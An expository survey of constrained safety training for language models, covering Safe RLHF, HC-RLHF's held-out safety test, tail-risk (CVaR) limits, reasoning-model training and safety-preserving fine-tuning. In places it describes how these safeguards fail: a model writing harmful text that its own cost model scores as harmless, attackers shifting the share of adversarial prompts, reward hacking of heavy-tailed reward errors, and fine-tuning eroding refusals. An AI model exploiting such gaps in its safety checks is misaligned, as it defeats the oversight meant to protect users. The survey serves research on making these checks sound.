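A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Annotators who give a single score have to trade one quality against the other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost C(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x should be positive if the response is harmful in any of 14 categories, and negative otherwise.

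Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as an action constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where R is the reward model's score. The cost limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A Lagrangian penalty enforces the limit, based on a moving average of the cost. Safe RLHF therefore applies pressure at every update, but it does not guarantee that each policy meets the limit, and it has no final safety test.

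The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. They trained it for three rounds. Before the second and third, they attacked the model to find new prompts that elicited harmful responses, and added these to the training data. After the third round, human annotators judged only 2.45% of responses harmful and also found the model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, all of which gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than their method did.

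Researchers still use this formulation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the same objective, using the cost model that Dai and colleagues released. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off as the model generates each response, without changing the model itself.

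### The penalty on distance from the reference model

Safe RLHF subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new model and the reference model, with β = 0.1. This discourages large average changes on the training prompts, which helps keep the text fluent. Unlike the step limit η, the penalty does not cap the distance between the models, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Each round of Safe RLHF also took the previous round's final model as its reference, so the total distance could keep growing.

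The penalty depends on how much the probabilities of responses change, not on whether the responses are harmful. Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful response once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred while scaling down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The harmful response is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. With β = 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.01 points of reward.

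The penalty also does not always protect against errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, to which this result does not apply.

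If the reference model is unsafe, the penalty also pulls the new model back towards unsafe behaviour. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, removed the penalty for this reason. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also notes that once training with the penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must reduce the average return, with the penalty included.

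### HC-RLHF: a pessimistic limit and a final test

In June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* combined Safe RLHF with the Seldonian framework. Its two-stage method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.

1. Train the model with an adjustable penalty, as in Safe RLHF, but under the stricter limit (average cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.
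2. Generate responses to the held-out prompts, score them with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost using Student's t-test. Release the model if the bound is at most d, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The first stage pushes every update toward safety, and the second tests the result. Only the second stage provides the Seldonian guarantee, which is approximate because the test is a t-test.

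The training limit is much stricter than the test. With batches of 128 responses, 4,000 test responses and δ = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a K of about 0.5, so training targets an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The larger training margin helps candidates pass, and it may explain much of HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF, which targets the limit itself.

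The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The researchers measured the failure rate on the smallest, with 1,000 training prompts, d = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 trials released an unsafe model. By itself, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test catches a bad model.

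A second experiment used each method to train LLaMA3.2-3B once at each of five cost limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. One trial per limit is too few to estimate how often either method fails.

The researchers also had another language model compare responses from the two methods. They call the judge GPT-4, but the appendix specifies GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version. The first row below uses safety-related prompts from the Safe RLHF project, and the other two use 100 random test prompts.

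| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF | LLaMA3.2-3B: win, tie, loss | Qwen2.5-3B: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, safety-related prompts | 28%, 55%, 17% | 35%, 45%, 20% |
| Helpfulness | 55%, 15%, 30% | 57%, 14%, 29% |
| Harmlessness | 46%, 25%, 29% | 49%, 18%, 33% |

HC-RLHF won more comparisons than it lost in every case. The evidence is stronger for helpfulness than for safety. The percentages for LLaMA on the safety-related prompts correspond to 23 wins and 14 losses. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

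### What the safety test certifies

HC-RLHF certifies the average score that a learned cost model gives to responses on a fixed distribution of prompts. Suppose 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −2 and the other five have a cost of +20. The average is

(95 × (−2) + 5 × 20)/100 = −0.9,

which is below a limit of 0. The upper confidence bound at δ = 0.1 is about −0.3 even with only these 100 responses, so the model passes although one response in twenty is very harmful. The pessimistic training limit would discourage this pattern, since the standard deviation is almost 5, but the theorem certifies only the average.

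Rare harms may not appear in the test. If one response in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing none.

The meaning of the limit depends on how the cost model was trained. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons between responses and on labels of "harmful" or "harmless", and the labels set the boundary at zero. HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the cost of every response would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so a cost below zero does not necessarily mean that a response is harmless.

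The cost model also makes mistakes. In Safe RLHF, the first round's cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly, but the cost models from the next two rounds were only about 85% accurate. If a language model learns to write harmful text that its cost model scores as harmless, testing it on held-out prompts will not reveal the problem, because the same cost model scores the test. An independent cost model or human judges could catch some of these errors.

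The HC-RLHF guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and +10 on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. If 5% of prompts are designed to defeat the safeguards, the overall average is −1.4 and the model meets a limit of 0. If attackers raise that share to 20%, the average rises to +0.4 and the same model exceeds the limit.

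Niu and colleagues found that Safe RLHF can make a model less safe. They applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded on seven benchmarks. The rate rose on all seven, including from 7.5% to 41.3% on HarmBench and from 1.4% to 14.4% on AdvBench. Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of the increase, but the rate also rose from 3.3% to 6.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark drawn from the Safe RLHF project's own data. Another likely reason is that a model already within the limit faces little penalty, so training for helpfulness can make it less safe until it reaches the limit.

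### Limits on the worst responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example with 95 mild responses and five harmful ones, the average cost of the worst 5% is 20, so the model would fail a CVaR limit of 0. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) use CVaR as a training objective. The objective affects every update, but training on it does not certify that the finished model meets a CVaR limit.

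Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, made a limit of this kind part of Safe RLHF. Their method, RAD, sorts the new model's costs and the reference model's costs from lowest to highest and compares the two lists position by position. At each position q between 0 and 1, it counts how much the new model's cost has fallen, with a weight w(q), and counts any increase as zero. The total must satisfy

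∫ w(q) · max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) ) dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the costs at that position and κ is the required improvement. An adjustable penalty weight enforces this during training, so RAD acts on every update and has no final test.

The weights matter because increases in cost count as zero. Suppose all the reference model's responses have a cost of 0, while 95% of the new model's have a cost of −12 and 5% have a cost of +50. With equal weights, the counted improvement is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which exceeds the κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, even though the worst responses are much worse than before. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, the counted improvement is zero and the model fails.

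Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version. Their cost model classified 97% of responses as safe for the CVaR version, 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for RAD with equal weights. The CVaR version's worst responses had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost over all responses was higher, and the reward model usually scored it as less helpful. On HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF better in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

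*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) makes the same objection to Safety-Gymnasium, where researchers usually report only average costs. A safety test of the tail would have little data, since only 40 of 4,000 responses fall in the worst 1%.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them on problems with checkable answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) notes that this training can weaken earlier safety training. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

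*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a Lagrangian penalty to GRPO, which again pushes every update toward satisfying the constraints without testing whether the updated model does. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies this method to language models acting as clinical agents and adds an action constraint that masks any action the simulated clinic does not allow. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead sets a safety threshold for each reasoning step while the model is in use. GPT-4 judged only about 90% of the responses above the threshold to be safe, so a learned safety score is an imperfect guide here too.

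Many developers leave out the penalty on distance from the reference model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as optional in this kind of training, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) switched it off even for safety training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to keep it. With the penalty, a normalized covariance between safety and task success bounds the change in a model's average safety score. If correct and wrong answers are equally safe, the optimal policy is as safe as the reference model. This result does not constrain the policies that training produces before reaching the optimum.

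Some methods reverse the usual roles, making safety the objective and the model's existing abilities the constraint. Niu and colleagues record the internal signals K that general tasks produce at a layer with weights W. They then project every update Δ so that ΔK = 0, which gives

(W + Δ)K = WK.

The layer therefore responds to those signals as before. In practice the method treats very weak signals as zero, so the protection is approximate. It also covers only abilities that the recorded tasks represent.

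Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters by a related method. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients for safety and reasoning. When they conflict, meaning that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

g_s − [ (g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] g_r.

For example, if the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−1, 2), the correction removes the part of g_s that would harm reasoning, leaving (0, 2). Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals without a loss of reasoning ability. The correction applies to every update, but it ignores effects proportional to the square of the step size, which can add up over many updates. It also protects reasoning rather than safety, which is still a reward that another language model assigns.

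*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) similarly projects each safety update away from directions that matter for general abilities and recalculates those directions periodically because they can change during training.

### Fine-tuning that preserves earlier safety training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that each fine-tuning step can weaken the model's safety training even when the data are harmless. Similarly, training a warehouse robot only on faster routes could make it less safe around people.

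Some methods correct the weight change after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines, projects the change onto directions associated with safety if it differs too much from them. *CSULoRA* (2026) instead looks for the smallest correction, keeping the part of the change that lies within those directions and shrinking the rest. Neither method measures the harm in the corrected model's responses, so neither is a safety test.

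Other methods restrict the training itself. AsFT, also described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, keeps the gradient aligned with the safety directions at every step. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a constrained optimization problem and places null-space constraints on the weight change.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step avoids every sensitive direction. As the weights change, the gradient can turn towards those directions. The distance moved along them then grows with the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, the damage is at least about

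γ²t⁴/8,

where γ measures how strongly the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply this amount by 16.

Springer and colleagues conclude that restrictions based on the starting point are inadequate, but their theorem is about unrestricted training that only starts in a harmless direction. A method that projects every step away from a fixed set of directions prevents all movement along them. Other directions may become sensitive as the model changes, however, so the method needs to update the set.

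In their experiments, fine-tuning two small models on any of seven datasets made the models more harmful. When they trained all the weights, a measure of overlap with the sensitive directions mostly distinguished the more dangerous datasets from the safer ones, but it didn't do so reliably with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. They did not test the fourth-power formula, and measuring γ in a large model still takes too much computation.

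Filtering the training data may not solve the problem either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning damaged safety about as much without the examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety. The model's internal representation of safety survived, but the later layers no longer reliably turned it into a refusal. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore constrains both the weights and the internal signals during fine-tuning. Whichever method a company uses, it can test the finished model's safety, but it needs new held-out prompts that include requests its own users are likely to make.
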